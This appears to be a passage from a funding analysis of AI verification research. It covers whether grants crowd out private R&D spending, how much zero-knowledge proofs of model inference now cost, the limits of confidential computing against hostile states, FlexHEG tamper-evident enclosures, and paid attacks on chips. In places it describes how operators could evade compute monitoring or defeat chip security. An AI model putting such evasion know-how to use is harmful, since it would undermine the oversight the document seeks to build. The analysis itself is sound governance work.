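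The later Phase II grants, of about $1 million each, did much less. Their only measurable effect was a small increase in patents, weighted by how often other patents cited them. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, in which Howell summarises her research, gives a likely reason. Almost 40% of Phase I winners never applied for Phase II, and a disproportionate number of these had found venture capital. The rules discouraged them from applying, because a company couldn't change its business strategy or be more than half owned by investors. So the programme offered its largest grants to a group that many of the most promising companies had already left. Larger grants might still work under rules that attracted stronger applicants.

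Howell also found signs of crowding-out among larger companies that won many awards. This might explain some of the disagreement with Wallsten, although the two also measured different outcomes, and a company can attract venture capital without spending more of its own revenue on research. Alonso-Borrego and colleagues give reasons why grants to repeat winners could either displace private money or add to it. Practice makes a company better at writing applications, whether or not it needs the money, but some research takes longer than one grant. A funder that refused all repeat applicants would sometimes cut off useful projects, such as a tamper-evident seal that is halfway through testing.

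### Defence research

The largest estimates of crowding-in come from defence. Moretti and colleagues used data on 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009, and separate data on French companies. They found that when government-funded research in an industry rises by 10%, private research there rises by about 5% to 6% the following year. In the 2020 working-paper version, they estimate that $3.03 billion of defence research in American aerospace in 2002 led to $1.95 billion of extra private research. That is about 64 cents per public dollar, more than eight times the figure from the 2022 meta-analysis.

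They suggest several ways this could happen. A defence contract might pay for a laboratory that the company then uses for civilian projects, or help a company that can't borrow enough. One company's discoveries might also give others in the industry something to build on. This last effect may explain some of the gap between the two figures, because most studies in the meta-analysis followed the companies that received money, whereas the industry data also cover their competitors.

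The 95% confidence interval around the preferred estimate is wide, implying that a 10% rise in public research could raise private research by anything from about 1% to 9%. The instrument also has a problem. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, an aircraft maker might have increased its research because it expected to sell more military aircraft, even if it received no research money. Moretti and colleagues checked this and found that defence spending on things other than research, such as equipment and wages, didn't predict private research. This makes the objection less likely, but they don't claim to have ruled it out.

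This study and Marino's seem to conflict even though French data support both, possibly because they measure the effects of different money. Moretti and colleagues relied on changes in defence funding, which made up about two-thirds of the research subsidies in their French sample and went to relatively few companies. Marino and colleagues looked at research subsidies in general and found crowding-in only among the few companies with the largest subsidies. Some of those companies may have been defence contractors, though this is only a guess.

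Government research can also be worthwhile whatever its effect on company budgets. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023, revised December 2025) examines all the significant changes since the Second World War in the research budgets of five American federal agencies. It estimates that non-defence government research returned 140% to 210% through higher long-run business productivity. This supports public research budgets as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the work companies would have paid for themselves.

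### When money raises wages

All the estimates so far measure spending, which can rise without any more research being done. Most research spending goes to staff pay. If a government funds more projects but the number of qualified people stays the same, employers will compete for them, and some of the new money will go to higher salaries.

Using American survey data, Goolsbee found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that government research spending significantly raised the wages of scientists and engineers, especially in fields close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. According to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), his data covered 1968 to 1994, and mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers gained as well. Civil, mining, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not. This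 difference makes it harder to argue that pay was simply rising for all engineers.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of research funding's effect may be 30% to 50% too high. If so, an estimated $1 million of extra research would really be about $670,000 to $770,000.

Higher wages also crowd out research at companies outside the programme. Goolsbee's example is a computer manufacturer that gets no federal money but has to pay its electrical engineers more because defence contractors are hiring them. With the same budget, it can afford fewer engineers. An ordinary study of crowding-out could miss this effect or even get its sign wrong, since a company that raises salaries to keep its staff will report higher research spending.

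The rise in private spending in the defence results could reflect higher labour costs instead of more research. The National Interest's *Note to Trump* quotes the original 2019 abstract of the paper by Moretti and colleagues, which said that the rise reflected more research employment and not just higher labour costs. The abstract of the 2020 revision omits that claim. Moretti and colleagues may have cut it for space, so its absence is only a weak reason to doubt it.

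For a field with very few engineers, the effect could be large. Milton estimates that there are about 15 full-time verification engineers; the other figures in this example are invented. If each engineer costs £150,000 a year, the total is £2.25 million. If a funder then offers another £2.25 million a year for the same kind of work, the result depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage increase in the number of engineers when pay rises by 1%.

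| Elasticity of supply | Engineers | Cost of each | Extra engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody else can do the work) | 15 | £300,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 21 | £212,000 | 6 |
| 3 | 25 | £178,000 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 30 | £150,000 | 15 |

With an elasticity of 1, the new funder would employ 10 or 11 engineers and could reasonably believe it had added that many to the field. But the existing funders' £2.25 million would now pay for 10 or 11 engineers instead of 15. The field would gain only about six engineers, even though no other funder had cut its budget.

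The top row is probably too pessimistic for AI verification. Goolsbee studied whole professions in which the federal government was a very large employer. Verification engineers come from much larger professions, such as chip design, cryptography and network security, and a £10 million programme would hardly affect pay in any of them. A funder that pays the going rate could hire from outside the field. That rate may be very high because AI companies and chip-makers want some of the same people, but engineers would then be expensive because of that demand, not because the grant had pushed up wages.

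Still, some of the work needs a rare combination of skills. An engineer who understands both AI accelerators and how an intelligence service can tamper with a sealed box may be very hard to replace, and training another could take years. A sudden increase in grants would then mostly move such people between projects. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, warned that subsidizing demand for scientists does little if the supply doesn't respond. That favours spending part of a verification budget on fellowships and retraining, and increasing grants gradually so that people have time to enter the field.

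Who gets the grant could also matter. *Defensive Hiring* reports that, in American industry data, more research spending by established companies predicts fewer new companies, especially where higher pay attracts few additional researchers. This is a correlation, and it covers all company research, subsidised or not. But a large grant to the best-known verification company could plausibly make it harder to start a competing one.

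A funder can check for some crowding-out by asking each recipient where its new staff came from. If eight of ten hires were already working on verification, the grant has added at most two people to the field, plus whoever replaced the other eight.

### What carries over to AI verification

Most of the companies in these studies had ordinary customers, or hoped to, so the results are most relevant to grants for adapting commercial tools. A company that sells confidential computing to banks resembles the research-intensive British firms that took subsidies without doing additional research. A young company with a prototype and no investors is more like Howell's Phase I winners. Her results favour small early grants for such companies, and rules that don't drive away those that find other funding.

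These findings are much less useful for a tool that only a treaty inspector would buy. The grants Howell studied worked partly by turning research projects into businesses that attracted investors. A prototype seal could pass every test and still attract no venture capital because it has no commercial customers. If no company is spending money on such a seal, a grant has no private spending to displace, but it may not attract any either. The 7.5-cent average is not informative here, and the larger concern becomes whether the grant displaces money from other public and philanthropic funders.

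Defence research seems a closer comparison, since the state is the main user of the results. But defence contractors can usually hope for a production order worth far more than the research contract, whereas nobody has promised to buy verification equipment. Shared costs are a better reason to expect some crowding-in. A laboratory that tests seals against skilled attackers could also test commercial security products, and companies might pay to use it.

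The research on uncertain projects is hard to apply. Arrow's argument suggests that grants should make the most difference in basic research, where private returns are lowest. Ugur and Trushin found instead that subsidies had less effect on basic research, or none, and more on work closer to the market. They think the uncertainty deters companies even when a subsidy covers part of the cost. Other studies they cite have conflicting results. A university or non-profit laboratory that depends on grants has no profitable alternative to weigh against the project, so it may behave quite differently from a company.

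Funders should also expect some relabelling. Howell and her co-authors studied American tax credits for angel investors, who put their own money into start-ups. The credits increased the number of angel investments by about 18% but don't appear to have created jobs or new high-tech companies. One reason was that company insiders and entrepreneurs' relatives, who would have invested anyway, now counted as angels. The same could happen with "AI verification" because the term is loose. A company could describe its existing work on attestation as verification research, which would make the field appear to grow without any new work being done.

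Even when a company would have paid for the same research, public money can change who gets to use the result. Howell and colleagues followed researchers at 22 American universities whose federal funding fell. The researchers became twice as likely to appear as inventors on patents, but they published less and were only about half as likely to start a high-tech company. This was partly because they shifted to private funders, who kept more control over the results. A tool that two rival governments have to inspect needs an open design, so a grant that displaces private money could still be worth making if it requires publication.

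No verification funder can settle these questions with a near-miss study of its own. Even with random assignment, detecting an increase as large as the one Howell found, from 10% to 19%, would take roughly 240 companies with grants and 240 without, at the usual standards of statistical reliability, and the field has fewer than a dozen projects. A funder will have to rely on case-by-case evidence, such as the budget and hiring plans a company had approved before it heard about the grant.

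## What do companies already fund in zero-knowledge proofs and confidential computing?

A funder deciding whether to pay for faster proofs or better attestation needs to forecast what companies will build in the next two to five years without its money. Both technologies have paying customers, and proofs of language models became much cheaper during 2026. But customer demand is far stronger for some of the features that AI verification needs than for others.

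### Who pays for zero-knowledge proofs

Much of the money for zero-knowledge proofs has come from the blockchain industry. Blockchains are the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, and a short proof lets every computer that keeps a ledger confirm a large batch of transactions without repeating the work. *Scaling Trust* (2026), a programme plan from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), attributes a decade of investment in this family of cryptography to the cryptocurrency industry and to large technology companies such as TikTok and Google. DARPA, the American defence research agency, has also funded it.

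Blockchain companies want proofs that are quick to check, but they may not need the proofs to hide data, since most ledgers are public. According to *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, a post by the proof software company Succinct, systems such as its own SP1 suit blockchains but offer no privacy by default. Checking a secret AI model would require that privacy. Succinct has designed an addition called VEIL to provide it, so this gap may close without a grant.

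Total spending is hard to estimate because blockchain companies' proof research is mixed in with their other engineering, but a single funding round gives some sense of the scale. Attestable, a start-up that makes proofs for language models, announced a $20 million seed round on 11 August 2026, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. That is slightly more than Milton's £15 million ceiling for all verification research aimed at international coordination. Some of the $20 million will presumably go on sales and administration, but even half of it would be large by the standards of AI verification.

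### What a proof costs now

Proving costs have fallen so fast that figures from 2024 are now misleading. In the table below, the figures for the academic system zkLLM and Anthropic's FlashProve come from a comparison in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which also presents Solberg's own system. The Attestable figure comes from a review, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model processes.

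| System | Date | Size of model | Tokens proved per second, on one graphics chip | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | Yes |
| Attestable | August 2026 | 31 billion | 53 | Company says so |
| Sable | November 2026 | 32.5 billion | 44 | No |
| FlashProve | November 2026 | 401 billion, of which 16 billion are active per token | About 111 | Yes |

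The table is only a rough guide because the chips and text lengths differ. Attestable's figure deserves less weight than the others because the company published it on its own blog and calls the results alpha.

Solberg's test used Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, to process 4,096 tokens, all but 16 of them in the prompt. The proof took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents at public rental prices, or about $16 per million tokens. Without a proof, the same work took about 1/50 of that time in Solberg's own software and about 1/90 in faster standard software. Each Sable proof also leaks a little information about the model's weights, and someone could reconstruct them after roughly 19,000 proofs. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for auditing open models.

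FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only the token that follows a 1,024-token passage. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary system takes to read the same prompt.

If proving an answer takes 50 times as much computing as producing it, few companies would prove every answer. They could instead prove a random sample, and proving one answer in a thousand would add 5% to their computing bill.

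Another drawback affects every answer, so sampling doesn't reduce it. Because ordinary AI arithmetic isn't exactly repeatable, Sable and FlashProve both replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and the company has to serve that version to its customers. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text, compared with 95.5% for a common compressed version. It scored 1.4 percentage points lower than the original on an exam-style test. When handling 32 requests at once, it generated text at 79% of the compressed version's speed. A company that competes on quality and price might reject the whole-number version even if the proofs were free.

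The older figures still shape opinion. *DiFR* (2025), which proposes a statistical check on AI services that takes less compute, cited a proving time of 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters and called proofs impractical for production. It also repeated an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens. That estimate assumes a separate proof for each token, but newer systems prove a whole answer at once.

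Company announcements can mislead in the opposite direction. In September 2025, Lagrange Labs claimed in *Lagrange Announces World's First Zero-Knowledge Proof of Google's Gemma3 Model* that its DeepProve software had produced the proof "without sacrificing performance". The Gemma 3 model that Xia and colleagues list for DeepProve has 270 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of Qwen2.5-32B. The software proved at most 86 tokens a minute.

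For the even smaller GPT-2, DeepProve's developers report up to 174 tokens a minute. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) also tested DeepProve on GPT-2 and reports 104 seconds for 16 tokens, or about nine a minute. The short text probably explains part of the difference, since going from 4 tokens to 32 multiplied the proving time by only about 1.8. A June survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), still classed systems like DeepProve as early-stage infrastructure.

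Per parameter and token, Sable takes 40 to 64 times less proving time than zkLLM did in 2024. Some of this reduction comes from using a newer chip and leaving out secrecy, though FlashProve includes secrecy and shows a similar gain per active parameter. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, but if this one continued, proving time would halve every four to six months. A grant that doubled proving speed might then bring the result forward by only about four to six months.

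### Proving which model a customer got

Customers of an AI service see only the text it returns. Song lists ways a provider could save money unnoticed, such as substituting a smaller model, compressing the advertised one, dropping part of a long conversation or shortening the model's reasoning. Customers therefore have a reason to pay for protection, and an honest provider might pay to distinguish itself from dishonest ones. Attestable's investors presumably expect a market for this protection, although many customers may be satisfied with a contract and a well-known brand.

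Some customers will choose cheaper checks over cryptographic proofs. Song writes that DiFR and similar methods work well when the checker has the weights, the full input and the random seed used to generate the answer. Customers of an open model can often get all three, so they have less need of a cryptographic proof than customers of a closed model, who can't.

Song's own design lets the provider keep its ordinary arithmetic. The provider records the computation as it runs, and a proof later checks randomly chosen pieces of it. At the default setting, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Song accepts this because the usual ways of cheating, such as swapping the whole model, affect nearly all of the computation. Lowering the tolerance from 50% to 10% would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work. The design is also much less mature than FlashProve.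 Its main test took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

Even a perfect proof of this kind would not be enough to enforce the inference rule, because it doesn't account for the chips' other work. As Song points out, it also doesn't show which chip did the computation, only that the provider holds a valid record of it.

Proofs of training are further behind. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning takes 122 to 249 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, even when the fine-tuning changes only a small addition to the model. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself, and training can take many thousands of steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids most of this proving time by proving that a finished model achieves a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chooses. The covered parts of a 512-token check take about 131 seconds for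 a model of 13 billion parameters, however long the training lasted. But the proof doesn't establish how much computing the training used or where it happened, and verifying most agreements to limit training would require that information.

### What confidential computing already offers

Chip-makers fund confidential computing as a feature they can sell. Cloud companies that rent out the chips also fund it, as do AI developers with model weights and customer data to protect. ARIA names Nvidia, Apple and OpenAI among the companies improving its performance, and the Ethereum Foundation, which supports a large blockchain, among the groups trying to make it more secure. Spending on it is even harder to add up than spending on proofs, because customers buy AI chips mainly for speed and chip-makers pay for the security features from the same design budget.

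Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative say that verifiers could already use the confidential computing on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, at a limited scale, for computations that aren't very sensitive. They doubt that industry will reach the level of security that states expect in arms control.

According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a write-up of a verification event by the research organisation FAR.AI, confidential computing is typically unsuitable for large-scale work on the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 2 terabytes of weights would fill at least 25 chips, and confidential computing would also have to protect the traffic between them. Developers of these models have the most valuable weights to protect, which gives chip-makers a strong reason to extend the protection to whole racks.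 The company Confidential AI presented some near-term approaches at the same event.

AI developers are also doing their own research. Anthropic has sketched a way to protect its users' data with confidential computing, but it calls the work early and doesn't promise a product.

A verifier that relied on attestation for Nvidia's chips would also miss part of Anthropic's work. In a video for investors, which the programmer Simon Willison transcribed, Anthropic says it trains and serves its Claude models on chips from Nvidia and AMD, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Attestation for Nvidia's chips doesn't extend to Trainium or TPUs. For its own convenience, Anthropic might like all four suppliers to use one attestation format, but the suppliers are competitors and may not want to make switching easier.

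### What would exist without a grant

The table below sorts the features that verification needs by what companies seem likely to do by about 2031 without grants. The forecast is based on the companies' incentives, and surprises are likely in the middle group.

| Feature | Without a grant | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Faster proofs that a particular model gave an answer | On commercial roadmaps | Customers want to know that they got the model they paid for |
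| Proofs that hide the model's weights | On commercial roadmaps | FlashProve has this, and Solberg plans to add it |
| Protected computing across many chips | On commercial roadmaps | The largest models are the most valuable to steal |
| Evidence that a service still uses the same weights as last month | Plausible by-product | Proof systems already commit to a fixed set of weights |
| One attestation format for several makers' chips | Plausible by-product | Useful to AI developers, less so to chip-makers |
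| Proofs of selected facts about training | Plausible by-product | Buyers may want evidence of a model's quality |
| A full account of everything a chip did | Absent | Customers care only about their own jobs |
| Proof of an entire large training run | Absent | Very high cost and few obvious buyers |
| Equipment that rival governments can take apart and trust | Absent | No commercial customer |

A grant for work already on companies' roadmaps would probably be redundant. Attestable, Anthropic and Solberg all announced fast systems between August and November 2026, so a two-year grant awarded now might pay for work that others finish in its first six months. The funder also would not need to pay to have the results published, since Solberg and Anthropic have already released their software.

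However, much of the private research isn't about AI. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 representative hardware designs for speeding up proofs and found reported machine learning tests for only three, all on convolutional networks, which are used mainly for images. Most designs speed up one cryptographic operation, but a different operation may take up most of the time needed to generate a language model's proof. The size of a blockchain budget can therefore be a poor guide to how much it helps AI verification.

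Private demand for proof research could also fall, because cryptocurrency prices swing widely and a crash might cut the budgets that pay for it. That risk justifies keeping some money in reserve but is only a weak reason to spend it now. A crash would be easy to see, and a funder could then hire experienced cryptographers who had lost their jobs, without bidding up wages.

ARIA identifies security based on physical properties, including circuits that are practically impossible to copy, as one area where researchers want to work but lack funding. ARIA was making the case for its own programme, so another funder should check this with the researchers. That funder should also find out what ARIA will fund, because the gap may be smaller by the time a new grant starts. ARIA's programme is mainly about AI agents that deal with one another, so its physical research may cover only part of what a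 treaty inspector needs.

Redirecting existing tools can be fairly cheap. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a modified version of DeepProve that checks a sample of a model's layers, which let the researchers try it on a 70-billion-parameter model, though only in a single run with test settings. Song, an independent researcher, did some of the work on FlashProve-Next with a consumer graphics card. A modest grant might persuade people like these to work on a treaty's requirements. But both projects concern proofs of which model gave an answer, and such proofs may soon have paying customers. The projects are therefore weak evidence that a small grant could draw researchers to a problem with no paying customers.

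## Should grants go to the hostile-state threats that commercial products leave out?

A bank that rents AI chips with confidential computing doesn't have to trust the cloud company's software or engineers, but it still has to trust the company that designed the chip and assume that nobody will take the chip to a laboratory and open it. A treaty verifier may not be able to make either assumption.

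### What a cloud customer can take for granted

According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an outside analysis of confidential computing on Nvidia's chips, the design aims to withstand an attacker who controls the host machine's operating system and can read and change the traffic between its main processor and the AI chip. Sophisticated physical attacks on the chip itself are out of scope.

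Other makers' products have much the same limits. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, confidential computing protects against software attacks, and the trend has been to give up resistance to physical attacks in exchange for very low overhead. On Nvidia's chips, the protection adds less than 7% overhead when running a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none with 70 billion. This trade-off suits cloud customers. Academic researchers often make the same assumptions. *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes a way to attest to facts about large generative models, trusts Nvidia's H100 hardware and leaves out physical attacks.

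| | Cloud customer | Treaty verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Trusts it, having chosen the product | May have to assume it works for the other side |
| Factory | Relies on the designer to supervise it | Needs its own evidence that the chips match their design |
| Site owner | Doubts its software and staff, but expects it to care about its reputation | Expects it to cheat with a government's help |
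| Physical access | Assumes nobody will attack the chip in a laboratory | Assumes somebody could, for months |
| Signing keys | Lets the chip-maker decide which software to approve | Needs a way to take that power away |

If China wanted to check a claim about an American data centre, a report signed by a chip from Nvidia, an American company, wouldn't reassure it much. American inspectors would have the same trouble with chips from Huawei. Baker and colleagues, in the RAND paper, consider the case in which the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud company and the user work together against the verifier as part of a government effort. Security engineers normally deal with a dishonest party by relying on a different one, but in this case there may be no one else to rely on. Researchers with physical access have already defeated current products, and Baker and colleagues report several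 cases in which individuals with little money got past the hardware security of leading companies.

The inspected state also has reason for doubt, because the verifier's equipment could be spying on it. The same problem arises in nuclear inspections, where an instrument that measures a warhead collects secrets. Designers therefore put the instrument behind an information barrier that protects the sensitive data. But as *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out, someone then has to show that the barrier works and contains no hidden functions. The paper's design avoids digital electronics, which leaves less to check. AI verification could benefit from the same approach, since two rival states will find it far easier to agree on a simple sensor than on a chip with billions of transistors.

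### The unsolved problems

Baker and colleagues listed eleven technical problems that were hard, neglected for their difficulty and important to verification. They excluded technology that would be easy to abuse, such as better lie detectors.

| Where the verifier looks | What researchers still had to do in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Inside the AI chip | Identify the code, model and data, even if the operator disguises them; match a scanned chip to its published design; develop openly tested security features; get those features into leading chips |
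| On the network | Build suitable taps; show from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work; build small clusters that both sides can secure |
| Around the chip | Build suitable sensors; predict what honest work should look like on them; spot code and data designed to fool a re-run; build tamper-proof server enclosures |

They left exact re-runs off the list because they thought engineers could manage them without much new research. The bit-exact method published in 2026 has since supported that judgement.

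As of early 2025, most of the listed problems were getting little or no work. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts, and many of the computer security specialists among them said the hostile-state threat differed from the ones they usually study. Most customers don't need these problems solved. A customer who trusts a chip's own counters, for example, doesn't need an external sensor to measure how hard the chip is working. Chip-makers also dislike giving up speed. One hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues it was "very difficult" to convince these companies that security might reduce performance.

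Some work has started since. The network taps and recomputation pilot described earlier address the second row of the table, and two recent projects address the third. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tries to recognise a chip's work from physical measurements. Its data include 930 genuine recordings and 680 adversarial ones, covering 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) checks what a chip's operator has declared against the electric current the chip draws, including cases where the operator hides episodes of training within ordinary service to users.

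Both projects are small. The 1,610 recordings last five seconds each, just over two hours in total. Pivotal Research supported one project and the MATS research programme supported the other, while Amodo supplied the Nvidia H200 for both. Much of the new experimental work, including Amodo's own, therefore relies on one company's equipment. A second, independent laboratory would be valuable beyond its own output because it could check the results.

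Progress on security inside the chip looks slower. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates attestation on AI chips as needing research before a regulator or treaty body could rely on it. Even much simpler equipment can be hard to buy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes the International Atomic Energy Agency's tamper-proof cameras as ideal for data centres, but they aren't commercially available. The paper suggests an ordinary security camera with some cryptographic features instead, though it leaves unconfirmed whether the camera records the time or place in its images.

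### The FlexHEG proposal

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would combine several of these pieces in one device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds an AI chip, its memory and a second chip called a guarantee processor. For the inference rule, it might work like this:

1. The operator declares that the AI chip will serve a particular model.
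2. The guarantee processor takes snapshots of the chip's memory and compares them with the declaration.
3. It signs a report using a private key stored inside the enclosure. Guarantee processors can also communicate with one another, which allows a single claim about a large cluster.
4. If anyone breaks into the enclosure, sensors trigger the erasure of the key, and the device can no longer sign reports.

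The enclosure could also disable the AI chip permanently after a break-in. A more ambitious version would block prohibited work from running. That would turn a checking device into an enforcement device, and a government might reasonably fear that a rival could use it to shut down the government's own data centres. *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025), a talk by one of the idea's proponents, presents it as a set of security requirements that include keeping the owner's trust and leaving no channel for covert surveillance. The requirements are sensible, but engineers have to show that a real device meets them.

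Proponents of such grants argue that cryptography alone is not enough. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, calls zero-knowledge proofs "egregiously expensive" for AI and warns that cheap tampering methods can defeat security that doesn't extend to the hardware. Proving costs fell during 2026, which has weakened the objection about expense but not the one about tampering.

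A prototype may be fairly cheap. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which ARIA commissioned, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that a tamper-evident enclosure would take 2 to 10 person-years and could be ready in one to three years. At £150,000 per engineer per year, staff would cost £300,000 to £1.5 million. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version of the full device in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Longview Philanthropy allowed two to three years for a new organisation to produce working FlexHEGs.

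All three estimates come from people who want these devices built, and none of the devices has yet been tested against an intelligence service. Producing them for millions of chips would also cost far more than designing one. Even so, the estimates suggest that a single ordinary grant could establish whether the enclosure is practical. Cooling would be an early test, since few operators will accept an enclosure that forces them to run their chips at half speed.

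### Hidden changes to the hardware

An enclosure offers little protection if someone altered the chip before sealing it in. A verifier can look for such changes by stripping down a random sample of chips layer by layer, photographing each layer with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the published design. Baker and colleagues note that modern chips can have up to 100 layers. They suggest saving time by stripping several copies to different depths at once, which destroys more chips. Engineers would then have to check the published design for hidden functions.

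The cost of checking AI chips by taking them apart depends on how many altered chips a cheat needs. The estimates here assume that taking a chip apart always reveals an alteration and that each chip costs $30,000. If the cheat has to alter one chip in ten, a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including an altered one, and the verifier destroys $870,000 worth of chips. If altering one in a thousand is enough, the verifier needs about 3,000 chips, worth $90 million, for the same chance. The same number of $500 sensors would cost $1.5 million. This is a strong argument for putting the security in separate, simple devices, even though they measure less of what the AI chip is doing.

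Longview invited survey research and position papers on hidden changes but did not prioritise direct work on detecting them. A grant for a practical inspection method would therefore probably not displace Longview's money. The work might suit a government better than a philanthropist, because it needs expensive microscopes and specialists whom intelligence agencies may already employ. Those agencies may also have made unpublished progress that a philanthropist would struggle to find out about.

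### Cheats who fear detection

Longview divides adversaries into three kinds, following a scheme it credits to Aarne and colleagues. Minimal adversaries, such as typical private companies, aren't actively looking for ways to break the rules. Covert adversaries will break them if they think they can get away with it. Overt adversaries, such as a hostile state that no longer cares about an agreement, break them openly.

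Longview thinks verifiers can check minimal adversaries without special hardware, and that no hardware is likely to stop overt ones from tampering. It therefore concentrates on covert adversaries, which a reasonable chance of detection might deter. A state that expects to gain from cheating unless someone catches it should hold back when the chance of detection exceeds a simple threshold:

**threshold = gain from cheating ÷ (gain from cheating + loss if caught)**

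If a state would gain 100 by cheating undetected and lose 300 if caught, a detection chance above 25% is enough to deter it. If it would lose only 25, the chance must be above 80%. If it would lose nothing, no seal can deter it. Governments don't calculate this neatly, and they may misjudge the odds, but this arithmetic shows why an imperfect seal can still be useful.

A state can also move from one category to another. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, leaves open what response would follow a violation and what would make that response a deterrent. Gan (2026) adds in *Agreements Have a Clock* that as computing power grows during a pause, a secret project needs less time to catch up with the most advanced AI, so other countries have less time to react. A state that was afraid to cheat in the first year might therefore cheat openly in the third,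 even if the seal still worked as well as before.

### Paying people to break things

Deterrence depends on potential cheats believing that the equipment works, and the most convincing evidence is that skilled people have tried to defeat it and failed. Baker and colleagues heard from academics that hardware companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to attack their products. They also quote Nvidia as saying it had no bug bounty programme, which would pay outsiders to report flaws. Companies that do run one rarely offer more than $100,000 for a hardware flaw, and an intelligence service could easily pay more.

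Longview was open to three ways of paying for attacks: dedicated teams, closed competitions among vetted applicants, and open competitions. An open competition may attract someone with an unusual idea, but a team that needs several months and costly equipment will want its money in advance. Baker and colleagues recommend developing a prototype before bringing in the best attackers, because they have little time to spare. That makes sense for new enclosures, but existing AI chips can go to the attackers now. This is urgent because manufacturers can fix some hardware flaws only in the next chip design.

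Chip-makers have the clearest reason to pay for such tests, so this part of the programme is the most likely to displace private spending. A grant to attack an Nvidia chip could save Nvidia money. However, a company that finds a flaw through its own testing may keep it quiet, even though verifiers need to know about it. A funder can make the grant more additional by requiring the team to publish its conclusions, though perhaps not every detail, after giving the chip-maker time to respond. The report should also state how much time and money the team had, because a team's failure to break a device in six months doesn't show that a state would fail.

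### The case for starting now

There seems to be very little private money for a grant to displace in work on hostile-state threats, which fits the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's doubts about whether industry will reach arms-control levels of security. The value of a grant therefore depends mostly on whether anyone uses the result and whether they get it in time.

Hardware takes years to develop, and Scher and Thiergart list FlexHEGs, mutually trusted data centres and chips that can run only certain kinds of AI work among the projects that have to start early. Suppose an enclosure takes two years to design and test, and attacking it, improving it and manufacturing it take another two. A funder who wants it for an agreement in 2031 has to begin in 2027. A political crisis might produce plenty of money in 2030, but that money could make up only some of the lost time.

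Delay also adds to the stock of chips that lack suitable security. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100 chips would cost $120 billion. Funders cannot stop companies from buying insecure chips in the meantime, but early research could influence future designs or produce safeguards that can be added around existing chips. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme for existing chips that places specialised devices in each data centre and runs the confidential checks in a separate, mutually verified data centre.

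### If nobody wants it

The strongest reason against these grants is that governments may never sign an agreement that needs the tools. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop verification before it reaches its technical limits. Better seals won't persuade a state that refuses to let foreigners into its data centres.

Better tools could still make an agreement more attractive. In Gan's model, countries can sustain an agreement if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either gains from cooperating. One version of the agreement lasts until month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and don't predict how real governments would behave. A research grant also can't guarantee that the cost of monitoring will halve.

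Some of the tools could help enforce American export controls as well as verify treaties. Longview wanted hardware that could do both, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes checks that the US Bureau of Industry and Security or an accredited auditor could carry out. A secure camera that records where chips are would help with both, while a network tap that proves a cluster did no training would do less for export enforcement. When two projects look equally good, a funder could reasonably choose the one that would be useful without a treaty, and leave open whether a purchase commitment could create a buyer for the other.

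### New chips and hidden data centres

Even if governments want the tools, each generation of chips may need new ones. An enclosure built for one server may not fit the next, and sensors may need new reference measurements because a different chip draws power differently.

Where a device is placed affects how quickly it becomes obsolete. Baker and colleagues estimate that a tap on an individual AI chip's connections would have to handle terabytes per second over proprietary links. Taps between servers would handle about 100 gigabytes per second and could use more open and modular equipment. They would probably be easier to adapt to new chips, but they would miss communication within each server.

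Longview required proposals to work with leading Nvidia chips, which helps make a prototype realistic but could tie it to one product. A funder could ask for a second demonstration on the next generation of chips and a record of how much work the team had to redo. In an invented case, if a design costs £3 million and 40% of the work is specific to one server, redoing that work for each new server costs £1.2 million. A funder should budget for these updates from the start or find someone to take them over. The specialists' experience and the methods for testing seals should stay useful for longer than the devices.

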